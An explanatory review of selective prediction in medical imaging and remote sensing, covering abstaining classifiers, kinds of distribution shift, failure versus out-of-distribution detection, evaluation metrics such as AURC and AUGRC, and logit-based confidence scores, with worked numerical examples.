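# Selective prediction and the detection of out-of-distribution errors in sensing and medical imaging

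## What an abstaining classifier is and how it can fail

Selective prediction is the part of machine learning concerned with models that can decline to answer. An ordinary image classifier labels every image it receives, including images it has no good basis for labelling. A selective classifier adds a rule that either releases or withholds the model's label for each input. Researchers call withholding the label abstention or rejection, and much of the literature calls the method classification with a reject option. A rejected input goes to a fallback, which may be a person, another system, or a safe state such as a stopped vehicle. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives two typical examples: a diagnostic model that passes a doubtful tumour to a radiologist, and an autonomous vehicle that slows down or stops in dense fog.

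The idea of letting a classifier abstain goes back to the 1950s, when C. K. Chow worked out which inputs it should refuse if errors and refusals each carry a known penalty. Medical scanners and vehicle sensors make the problem harder because their data keep changing after training ends. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* that most failures occur when the data in use differ from the training data. The rule for abstaining usually relies on the confidence of the same network that makes the mistake, and that confidence may be high even when the network misclassifies an unfamiliar scan.

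### Score, threshold, coverage and risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The classifier $f$ maps an input $x$, say a scan, to one of a fixed list of labels. The selection function $g$ decides whether the label goes out. To build $g$, one needs a confidence score $\kappa(x)$, a number that ranks predictions from most to least trusted, and a threshold $\theta$:

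$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When $g(x)=1$ the output is $f(x)$, and when $g(x)=0$ it is "don't know". (Some authors use a score that measures uncertainty, so the inequality runs the other way. Rabanser accepts an input when the score is at or below the threshold.)

Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the inputs it answers:

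$$\text{coverage} = \phi = E_P[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and $E_P$ is the average over the distribution $P$ from which inputs and labels come. On a finite set of labelled scans, coverage is the fraction of scans accepted, and selective risk is the fraction of accepted scans that the classifier gets wrong.

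Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage over all thresholds. Whoever deploys the classifier has to pick a point on that curve, usually using a calibration set of labelled data held back for the purpose.

The score need not be a probability, since only the order in which it ranks predictions matters. If the scores are non-negative, squaring them and the threshold leaves the same scans accepted. An ideal score would rank every wrong prediction below every right one, so that some threshold removed only the errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv say that one cannot expect to have such a score. Probability calibration, which aims to match confidence to average accuracy, does not help much either. A classifier that is right on 90% of its inputs and reports a confidence of 0.9 on every one is perfectly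 calibrated, but its scores cannot be used to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

Coverage and selective risk are averages over a particular stream of inputs, represented by $P$ in the formulas, and are undefined until someone specifies that stream. A selective risk measured on scans from the hospital that supplied the training data describes performance only on that hospital's scans.

### How deployment data come to differ from training data

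An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This definition covers changes with very different consequences, so it helps to identify what has changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) does this with three variables: the image $X$, the label $Y$, and the patient's actual anatomy $Z$, which nobody observes directly and which the image measures imperfectly.

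The simplest change is corruption, where the scene or patient is of a familiar kind but the image is degraded. Bungert and colleagues altered the brightness of medical images and added motion blur, elastic distortion and noise. In one of their examples, brightening a photograph of a malignant skin lesion makes the skin look lighter and smoother, as benign lesions tend to look, and the classifier misclassifies it. Cloud and motion blur similarly degrade satellite images, and both are among the disturbances in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large pretrained models for Earth observation.

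A new device or site changes how anatomy turns into an image, $P(X \mid Z)$. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. In their example, researchers develop a prostate cancer model on a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, and clinics then use it with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners. A vehicle maker that replaces one camera with another makes the same kind of change. Satellite images from another season are a related case, which *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) groups with scans from other scanners and clinical sites.

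Moving a model to a new site usually changes several things at once. In the prostate example, the research patients are also younger than the clinic's, so their prostates differ in size and appearance, and a model trained on a mixture of the two sources might learn that image quality predicts cancer. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* provides a real example, comparing test data from Duke University, Emory University and a dataset called iCAD. Of the Duke test cases, 36 out of 78 were malignant, compared with 27 out of 103 at Emory and 447 out of 449 in iCAD. The Emory patients were younger than those at Duke, and a larger share of them were Black. Because all the models in the study performed worse after the move, its authors think the change in the data is the likely cause. It is hard to say how much each difference contributed.

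A known disease can also take a form that the training data did not include. Castro and colleagues call this manifestation shift, a change in $P(Z \mid Y)$ in which the same diagnosis comes with different anatomy. Bungert and colleagues simulated it by keeping two kinds of skin lesion out of training, one benign (keratosis-like lesions) and one malignant (actinic keratosis, in their labelling). Some of the held-out benign lesions had the rough surface and irregular outline of the malignant lesions in the training set, and the classifier labelled them malignant. In wildlife photographs, the equivalent is an animal of a known category but an unseen breed, such as a kind of ape absent from the training set.

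Semantic shift occurs when the true class is not among the classes the classifier can choose from. Bungert and colleagues built their chest X-ray task by pooling three public collections and keeping only the findings that all three label. The classifier therefore cannot be right about a patient whose only finding is outside that shared set. Jaeger and colleagues created semantic shift in images from camera traps, the automatic cameras that ecologists use to record wildlife, by removing 40% of the classes from training and showing them to the classifier afterwards.

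Finally, the relation between input and label can change while the images stay the same. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, and give the example of health centres in one project that use slightly different grading scales. In remote sensing, suppose one mapping agency counts land as forest from 10% tree cover and another from 30%. A satellite image of land with 20% tree cover is then correctly labelled forest by the first agency and non-forest by the second. A confidence score that depends only on the image cannot detect this change, because the image may be ordinary.

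Covariate shift, in the strict sense used in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), means that the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Jaeger and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any shift in which the image still belongs to one of the training categories. The skin lesions fit the looser definition because they are still either benign or malignant. They may not fit the strict one, because the relation between image and label can also change. For example, rough, irregular lesions may be nearly always malignant in the training data but mostly benign in the new clinic, and even a model that learned the old relation perfectly would then misclassify many of them.

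### Four cases and two kinds of mistake

Whether an input is familiar and whether the prediction is right are separate matters, and together they give four cases.

A familiar input with a right prediction should go through. A familiar input with a wrong prediction should not, and such errors are common enough without any shift: the image may lack the evidence for its own label, or the model may simply fit that region of the data badly. An OOD input with a wrong prediction should also be stopped. The awkward case is the OOD input that the classifier gets right, for example a clear scan from a new machine. Rejecting it for being unfamiliar protects nobody and costs the radiologist a reading. (For a new class this case is empty, since every label the classifier can give is wrong.)

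The usual reasons for abstaining do not correspond exactly to these cases. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs that lie where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for inputs that lie where there was little or no training data. Both are reasons to doubt a prediction, but the prediction may still be correct. OOD scores in medical imaging may also mistake difficult but familiar cases for OOD inputs, according to *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026). Researchers have mostly studied OOD detection and error prediction separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current metrics largely treat the two as independent, although a deployed system receives familiar and unfamiliar inputs in one stream.

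The rule itself can go wrong in two ways. A silent failure is a wrong prediction with a confidence score high enough to be accepted. A false alarm is a right prediction that the rule rejects. False alarms are visible because they create extra work for the fallback, but a silent failure prompts no review and can go unnoticed all the way to a diagnosis. The labels are worth checking in each paper, because Jaeger and colleagues count silent failures as "false positives", while Bungert and colleagues count them as "false negatives".

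Rabanser notes that unreliable confidence under distribution shift makes a classifier abstain too often or accept inputs it should have refused. *Beyond Accuracy* documents silent failures, the second mistake, in satellite images, where the models' confidence in their wrong predictions stays high as the disturbance grows. Bungert and colleagues found no confidence score that reliably prevented silent failures in medical images.

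### A worked example with 1,000 scans

The following example and its numbers are invented to show how the quantities are related. A hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 scans. Of these, 800 come from the scanner that supplied the training data, and the classifier misreads 40 of them. The other 200 come from a new scanner, and it misreads 60. The rejection rule rejects 60 scans from the original scanner, including 25 that the classifier misread, and 90 from the new scanner, including 30 that it misread.

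| | Scans | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted (silent failure) | Right, rejected (false alarm) | Wrong, rejected (caught error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanner | 800 | 725 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| New scanner | 200 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Both | 1,000 | 805 | 45 | 95 | 55 |

The rule accepts 850 of the 1,000 scans, so coverage is 85%. Of the 850, 45 are wrong, so selective risk is 45/850, or 5.3%. Without the rule, the error rate would be 10%, so sending 150 scans to a radiologist nearly halves the error rate on the scans the classifier keeps. The radiologist still has to read all 150, including 95 that the classifier had read correctly, because the rule does not supply the right reading when it catches an error.

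The result looks much worse when split by scanner. On the familiar machine, the error rate falls from 5% to 2.0% (15 of 740 accepted scans). On the new one, it falls only from 30% to 27.3% (30 of 110), even though the rule refused nearly half of that machine's scans. The new machine accounts for one fifth of all scans but two thirds of the silent failures.

Comparing the rule with random selection shows why. The rule rejected 60 familiar scans, of which the classifier had misread 25, whereas a random 60 would be expected to include 3 misread scans. It rejected 90 new scans, of which 30 were misread, whereas a random 90 would be expected to include 27. The score does respond to the new scanner. It is lower on those scans, and the rule rejects 45% of them, against 7.5% of the familiar ones. But while the score helps identify misread scans among the familiar ones, it gives almost no information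 about which of the new scans the classifier has misread.

Overall coverage and selective risk also depend on the share of scans that comes from each machine. If the new scanner's share rises to half and the rule still treats each machine's scans as before, coverage drops to about 74% and selective risk rises to 11.4%, with no change to the classifier, the score or the threshold. If the hospital retires the old machine, coverage is 55% and selective risk is 27.3%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* makes the general point for ordinary error rates that a good average on held-out test data can hide failures in deployment if the model does worse on the kinds of input that are more common there.

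The hospital in the example can see the problem because it knows which machine took each scan, but the relevant information is not always available. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a simulation study, found that performance fell considerably on images of poor quality and on patients with other illnesses. Its authors argue that clinics may not routinely assess either attribute once a system is in use, in which case they could not break down the results by image quality or other illnesses.

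## Deciding what the classifier must catch, and measuring it

A rejection rule can aim to catch inputs that are unlike the training data (OOD detection) or predictions that are wrong (failure detection). The same confidence score is often used for both. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, treat OOD detection and failure detection as two ways of testing a rule, because researchers build the rules in much the same way. They then test a rule by comparing the inputs it rejects with labels for either "unfamiliar" or "misclassified".

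The choice matters a good deal in the hospital example, where the classifier misclassified 40 of the 800 scans from the familiar scanner and 60 of the 200 from the new one. The table compares the original rule with two perfect rules.

| Rule | Scans rejected | Right readings rejected | Errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 150 | 95 | 45 | 85% | 5.3% |
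| Perfect OOD detector | 200 | 140 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% |
| Perfect failure detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0% |

The perfect OOD detector barely improves on the original rule. It sends the radiologist 140 scans that the classifier classified correctly and accepts all 40 errors from the familiar scanner.

The table makes failure detection look better than it would be in practice, though, where the choice is between two imperfect rules. Perfect OOD detection may be easy in this hospital, since the image file usually records which machine took the scan. Perfect failure detection is as hard as the diagnosis itself, because if the only possible labels are benign and malignant, detecting that "benign" is wrong also gives the right answer.

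### The case for each target

Failure detection matches what the user wants, which is to avoid acting on wrong predictions. It also has a clear definition. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label, and they call the detection of everything else out-of-model-scope detection. The scope belongs to one particular classifier. If the hospital retrains its network, the set of scans that the rule should reject changes, even though the scanners stay the same.

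OOD detection has no such clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No point in that series marks where the images become OOD. An accuracy cutoff could define when a set of images is OOD, but not whether a single image is. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose rejection thresholds, avoids the problem by judging a rule by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the images come from.

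The main practical argument for OOD detection is that it needs no error labels. A hospital that installs a new machine has hundreds of scans from it long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. The hospital can use those scans right away to check whether a score separates them from the old machine's scans, but it needs the diagnoses to check whether the score separates right readings from wrong ones.

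OOD detection also suits semantic shift and stray inputs such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model. None of the model's labels is correct for these images, so detecting OOD inputs also detects the model's errors, and a rule that recognises the image as foreign is enough.

Engineers working on camera-guided aircraft landing have proposed a third target. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the model's internal picture of the situation, and the last of these still lacks a monitor. The paper proposes rejecting an image when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its prediction normally relies. An image can look ordinary and produce a confident output while those features are absent. (The paper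 also calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", which is not the meaning Guérin and colleagues give the phrase, since a prediction can rest on the right features and still be wrong.)

### How strong the objections to OOD detection are

Guérin and colleagues knew which of their test images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many classification errors it caught. They paired each of three image collections with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with degraded images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three with adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to fool the network. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. For new classes, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The detector did worse on degraded and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

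The 93% figure depends heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier misreads 50 of 1,000 familiar images. Adding 1,000 images of new classes, all of which it must misread, brings the total to 1,050 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of them. With only 50 new-class images, it catches half. Research tests often have large OOD sets, whereas a clinic may rarely see a new disease, so the share of errors missed in use could be much larger than 7%. Even a perfect OOD detector misses some errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), also on aircraft landing, accepts this and describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

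The second experiment by Guérin and colleagues provides weaker evidence. They compared six existing detectors across the 54 scenarios and found that the ranking depended on whether the detectors were scored on catching errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training data in the network's feature space and rejects whatever falls outside them, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as the most cautious when scored on OOD detection. The other five methods need a threshold, and the researchers chose the one that gave each method its best F1 score, a measure that balances errors caught against false alarms. Finding that threshold in deployment would require labels, so the comparison shows these five methods at their best.

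*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection, that the usual scores cannot be expected to detect OOD inputs, even if that is the right target. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs almost the same way as the cats, because nothing in training had required it to tell them apart. A score based on distance from the training classes gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen familiar image above a randomly chosen OOD one.

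Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a related problem. They measure doubt about which known label applies, but a classifier can be unsure about a familiar input and confident about an OOD one. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show several objects, and uncertainty scores separated those photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, the same kind of score did no better than chance.

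Half of this evidence no longer counts if the target is failure detection. Low confidence is reasonable for a photograph of two objects, since the classifier may well pick the one that the official label does not name. Low confidence there is a mistake only in a test of OOD detection. The striped textures are a problem for both targets, because the classifier labels them wrongly with ordinary confidence.

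Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much error no scoring method could remove. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features for both familiar and OOD images, and treated its remaining error as the minimum possible. For the hardest OOD set, this error stayed above 5% even with a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. It is not a strict minimum, since a curved boundary might separate the two groups better. But existing scores did much worse than the linear classifier, so the features allow better detection than those scores achieve.

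Training a network to flag unfamiliar images can also make it worse at classifying them. In outlier exposure, developers train the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unrelated images. When Li and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy on degraded or restyled images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A hospital with a new scanner would usually rather have a classifier that reads the new scans accurately than one that only flags them as new.

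Jaeger and colleagues criticize most papers on OOD detection for testing only whether a score detects a change in the data, when the stated aim is to catch the failures of a defined classifier. Such a test rewards a score for accepting a familiar image even when the classifier gets it wrong. A hospital that wants fewer misreadings therefore has good reason to make failure detection the main test. OOD detection is still useful as a warning that the data have changed, and for inputs that have no valid label.

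### Rejecting both with one rule

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study how to reject both OOD images and in-distribution images that the classifier misclassifies, a combined problem known as SCOD. In SCOD, mistaking an in-distribution image for an OOD one does no harm if the classifier would have misclassified it anyway, but it does matter if correct and incorrect predictions on in-distribution images are confused, which an OOD test ignores.

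A cost function makes the trade-off explicit. The rejection rule in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) minimises a sum of three terms:

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{wrong and accepted}) + c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{rejected}) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{accepted}).$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of familiar inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ that of OOD inputs. The price $c_{\text{in}}$ applies to rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ to accepting an OOD one, and what is left of 1 to accepting a misread familiar input. For a single image $x$, one compares the cost of accepting with the cost of rejecting and divides both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The cheaper choice is to reject when

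$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-s(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}},$$

where $s(x)$ is the estimated probability that the classifier's label is right, given that the image is familiar.

With $c_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, misreading a familiar image has a weight of 0.5. An image with $s=0.9$ that is ten times as likely under the familiar distribution as under the OOD one scores $0.5\times0.1+0.3\times0.1=0.08$, and the rule accepts it. With $s=0.5$ and the same ratio, the score is 0.28 and the rule rejects the image as doubtful. With $s=0.9$ but equal likelihood under both distributions, the score is 0.35 and the rule rejects the image as probably OOD. The rule adds two quantities, so their values matter as well as how they rank images, and badly calibrated probabilities can change which images it rejects.

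*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the same form from its own cost model. The best score is a weighted sum of the expected error and the likelihood ratio $P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}}$. If no OOD inputs are expected, only the expected error remains, as in the classical theory of rejection.

The ratio is hard to estimate because training data give no information about $P_{\text{out}}$. Using the familiar density alone and rejecting rare inputs can lead to errors, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and OOD values follow the same curve centred on 2. Suppose both kinds are about equally common. The value −3 is very rare among familiar inputs but about 3,000 times rarer among OOD ones, so it is almost certainly familiar, yet a rule based on rarity would reject it. The same rule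 would accept 1.5, which is quite ordinary for a familiar input but 2.7 times as likely to be OOD.

*SCOD* (2024) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to solve the combined problem reliably. OOD detection may not need error labels, but it needs either a sample of the unfamiliar inputs or an assumption about what they look like.

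The cost function can also be misleading when applied to a new scanner, because it adds $c_{\text{out}}$ for every accepted OOD input, even if the classifier reads it correctly. This is appropriate for new diseases, where every answer is wrong, but in the hospital example it would penalise the rule for accepting any of the 140 new scans that the classifier reads correctly. The sensible course is to reserve $P_{\text{out}}$ for inputs without a valid label and to count the new scanner's images with the familiar ones, where only errors and unnecessary rejections are penalised.

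### What each metric measures and hides

The AUROC for errors is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC for OOD inputs is defined the same way but compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Papers often report either one as "AUROC", though a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

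In the hospital example, we can treat the accept-or-reject decision as a two-valued score. The perfect OOD detector then has an OOD AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.69 for the original rule, but both have an AUROC of 0.72 for detecting errors. If a paper reported only the OOD AUROC, the perfect detector would look like a large improvement, even though it is no better than the original rule at separating correct readings from wrong ones.

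In OOD tests, the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95) is the share of OOD inputs that pass at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet and found an average above 60% for scores based on the classifier's outputs. At the hospital, a rate of 60% means accepting 760 familiar scans and 120 new ones. The metric doesn't show which of the 120 the classifier misread, and the number misread could be anything from 0 to 60. It also fixes the false alarm rate on familiar inputs at 5%, which may not suit the clinic.

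The AUROC for errors has a different blind spot, which is the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that makes many errors, all of them easy to spot, can have a higher AUROC than one that makes a few difficult ones. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) takes accuracy into account by averaging selective risk over all coverage levels:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted at coverage } c)\,dc.$$

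Excess AURC is a classifier's AURC minus the lowest AURC it could have, which it would reach if every error ranked below every correct prediction. The subtraction is meant to leave a measure of ranking alone. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that excess AURC still varies with accuracy.

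The subtraction also relies on an ideal curve that may be unattainable. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes this curve for a classifier with overall accuracy $a$. A perfect ranking has no errors up to coverage $a$, and accuracy $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The hospital's classifier is right on 90% of scans, so at 85% coverage the ideal selective risk is zero, compared with 5.3% for the original rule. Excess AURC is the area of this gap over all coverages. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: labels that the image cannot settle, limits of the classifier, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. If a scan lacks the evidence for its diagnosis, no score computed from the scan could have ranked it perfectly, so a large excess AURC does not prove that the score is at fault.

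Traub and colleagues propose a different average, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC):

$$\text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong and accepted at coverage } c)\,dc.$$

AURC divides the number of accepted errors by the number of accepted inputs, while AUGRC divides it by the total number of inputs. AUGRC is therefore the average rate of silent failures over all thresholds.

### Ten predictions, ranked by hand

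Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, eight right and two wrong. If we rank all ten from most to least confident, the wrong ones are third and tenth.

Accepting one more prediction at a time gives selective risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. Their average is the AURC, 0.153. The best possible order puts the errors at ranks 9 and 10 and gives an average of 0.031, so the excess AURC is 0.122.

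For AUGRC, the divisor stays at ten throughout. The values are 0 and 0, then 0.1 seven times, then 0.2, and their average is 0.09, against a best possible 0.03. (Traub and colleagues also give a formula for a continuous curve, which yields 0.08 and 0.02. The difference between actual and best is 0.06 either way.)

The error AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one ranks higher. Eight right predictions and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. Two right predictions rank above the error at rank 3, and all eight rank above the error at rank 10, so the AUROC is 10/16, or 0.625.

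Moving the errors shows how the metrics differ.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 (best order) | 80% | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3, 10 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.153 | 0.122 | 0.09 |
| 6, 7 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.429 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.18 |

Moving one error from rank 3 to rank 1 nearly doubles the AURC, because the risk is 100% when the only accepted prediction is an error. AUGRC rises only from 0.09 to 0.11. In the last two rows, the final classifier makes more errors and ranks them worse, yet its AURC is lower, which should indicate better performance. AUGRC puts the two classifiers in the expected order.

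This happens with real data too. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a learned rejection score with an uncertainty score that averages repeated runs of the network with parts of it randomly switched off. The learned score had higher accuracy and better ranking, but the uncertainty score had the better AURC. The cause was a few highly confident errors, out of 446 in total, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which of the 13 scores were in the top three on five of six datasets. Three of these researchers had earlier recommended AURC as the primary metric, in the study by Jaeger and colleagues.

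AUGRC has its own limits. A classifier with 98% accuracy and a random confidence score has an AUGRC of about 0.01, while one with 80% accuracy and a perfect score has 0.02. The first produces fewer silent failures on average, but the comparison doesn't show which confidence score is better. AUGRC also gives the rankings "3, 10" and "6, 7" the same value. If the clinic accepts half the predictions, the first ranking lets through one error and the second none. At 90% coverage, the first lets through one and the second two. Averaging over thresholds hides this difference, so a study meant to inform deployment should also report the selective risk at the coverage the clinic intends to use.

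### Designing a fair test

Some methods change the classifier as well as producing the score, so a test has to evaluate the two together. Jaeger and colleagues show this with ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate whether the first is right. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a better error AUROC than a simple baseline, the highest class probability averaged over random runs. But each method had its own classifier, so the error AUROC compared them on different sets of errors, and the baseline's training had also made its classifier more accurate. On AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score detects errors, the baseline did better, by 0.067 to 0.073 on CIFAR-100 and very narrowly on CIFAR-10. Keeping the network design and training procedure the same wherever possible removes other sources of difference.

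Testing on only one kind of shift can be misleading about which method is better. Jaeger and colleagues compared the highest class probability with a distance-based OOD score on a CIFAR-100 classifier. When the test added images of new classes from CIFAR-10, the distance score had the better (lower) AURC, 0.219 against 0.238. When the test images were unseen varieties of known classes, its AURC was more than twice as high as that of the class probability, 0.158 against 0.070. The full benchmark also included 15 types of image corruption at five levels of severity. Across it, the methods from OOD research did best on images from an entirely different context, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. The plain class probability usually did better on the milder changes that a hospital or a vehicle maker is more likely to meet.

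In their tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the familiar images that the classifier misread, to concentrate on the new classes. The results show whether a score separates new classes from correct predictions, which is easier than separating both new classes and misread familiar images from correct predictions. A test of this combined problem has to keep the misread familiar images. It also has to state the share of OOD inputs, because the result depends on that share.

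An evaluation should report results for each site as well as overall. In the hospital example, the original rule has an error AUROC of 0.72 over all scans, which looks moderately useful. But its AUROC is 0.79 on the familiar scanner and 0.54, close to chance, on the new one. Part of the overall figure comes from the rule's tendency to reject images from the new scanner, which the classifier misreads more often.

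Results also need to be split by class, because most metrics count every error equally. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that accuracy alone often fails when some classes are rare. Suppose a rule accepts 1,000 skin lesions, 40 of them malignant, with a selective risk of 2%. If all 20 errors are malignant lesions labelled benign, the system has missed half the cancers among the lesions it accepted. AURC and AUGRC can use a loss that weights such errors more heavily, whereas the error AUROC uses only whether each prediction is right or wrong. Splitting results by site and class leaves fewer errors in each group, which makes the estimates less certain.

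The score must be built without the OOD data used to test it. When Li and colleagues restricted a distance-based score to the feature directions that best separated a particular OOD set from the familiar images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD set made detection worse on others. A study that tuned its score this way would report a large improvement that would not hold at another hospital.

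The OOD data for the final test should differ in kind from anything that developers used for training or for choosing settings. Using separate images is not enough if the two sets are alike. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Thresholds should also be set on a separate calibration set.

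The numerical precision used to store class probabilities can change the outcome of a comparison. Networks often give probabilities so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1, which loses the order among those predictions. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, Jaeger and colleagues measured an error AUROC of 0.949 with 64-bit numbers and 0.859 with the usual 32-bit ones. A new method could therefore appear to beat the plain class probability by several points only because of rounding in the baseline. Results also vary by chance between training runs. On a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, they varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs, compared with five for most other datasets.

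## Choosing the score that ranks predictions by reliability

Most confidence scores use numbers that a classifier already computes to choose a label. The network first turns an image into a vector $z$ of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called features. A final layer then multiplies $z$ by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, $\ell = Wz + b$, which gives one number per class, called a logit. The label is the class with the largest logit. A score can use the logits, compare several networks, measure where the features lie, or come from an extra component trained to recognise errors.

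### Scores computed from the logits

The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability. It did well on mild shifts in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. For logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the MSP is 54.6/58.3, or 0.936.

Entropy uses all the probabilities:

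$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, so low entropy counts as high confidence. Entropy and maximum softmax probability (MSP) always rank images in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, probabilities of (0.60, 0.40, 0) have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) have an entropy of 0.93. Entropy therefore ranks the first prediction higher, while MSP ranks the second higher. If the probabilities are accurate for each image, MSP is the better choice for catching errors, because the chance of an error is then exactly 1 minus the MSP.

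The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}.$$

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) uses 1 minus this quantity as a measure of uncertainty, which gives the same ranking. For logits (4, 1, 0), the energy score is 4.07. Adding 10 to every logit raises it to 14.07 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the energy score keeps information about the overall level of the logits that softmax discards. *VOLTA* (2026) notes that the logarithm of the MSP is the largest logit minus the energy score, here 4 − 4.07. The overall level may drop on unfamiliar images, but the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training does not fix that level directly.

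These scores need one pass through the network and a little arithmetic. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, compared some of them on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy. MSP and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.923 for detecting errors, while distance from the centre of the predicted class in feature space had 0.822. Combining all three with logistic regression gave 0.881, which shows that adding signals to MSP can make the ranking worse. The experiment used one training run, no distribution shift and a very simple distance, so it is weak evidence about distance scores in general.

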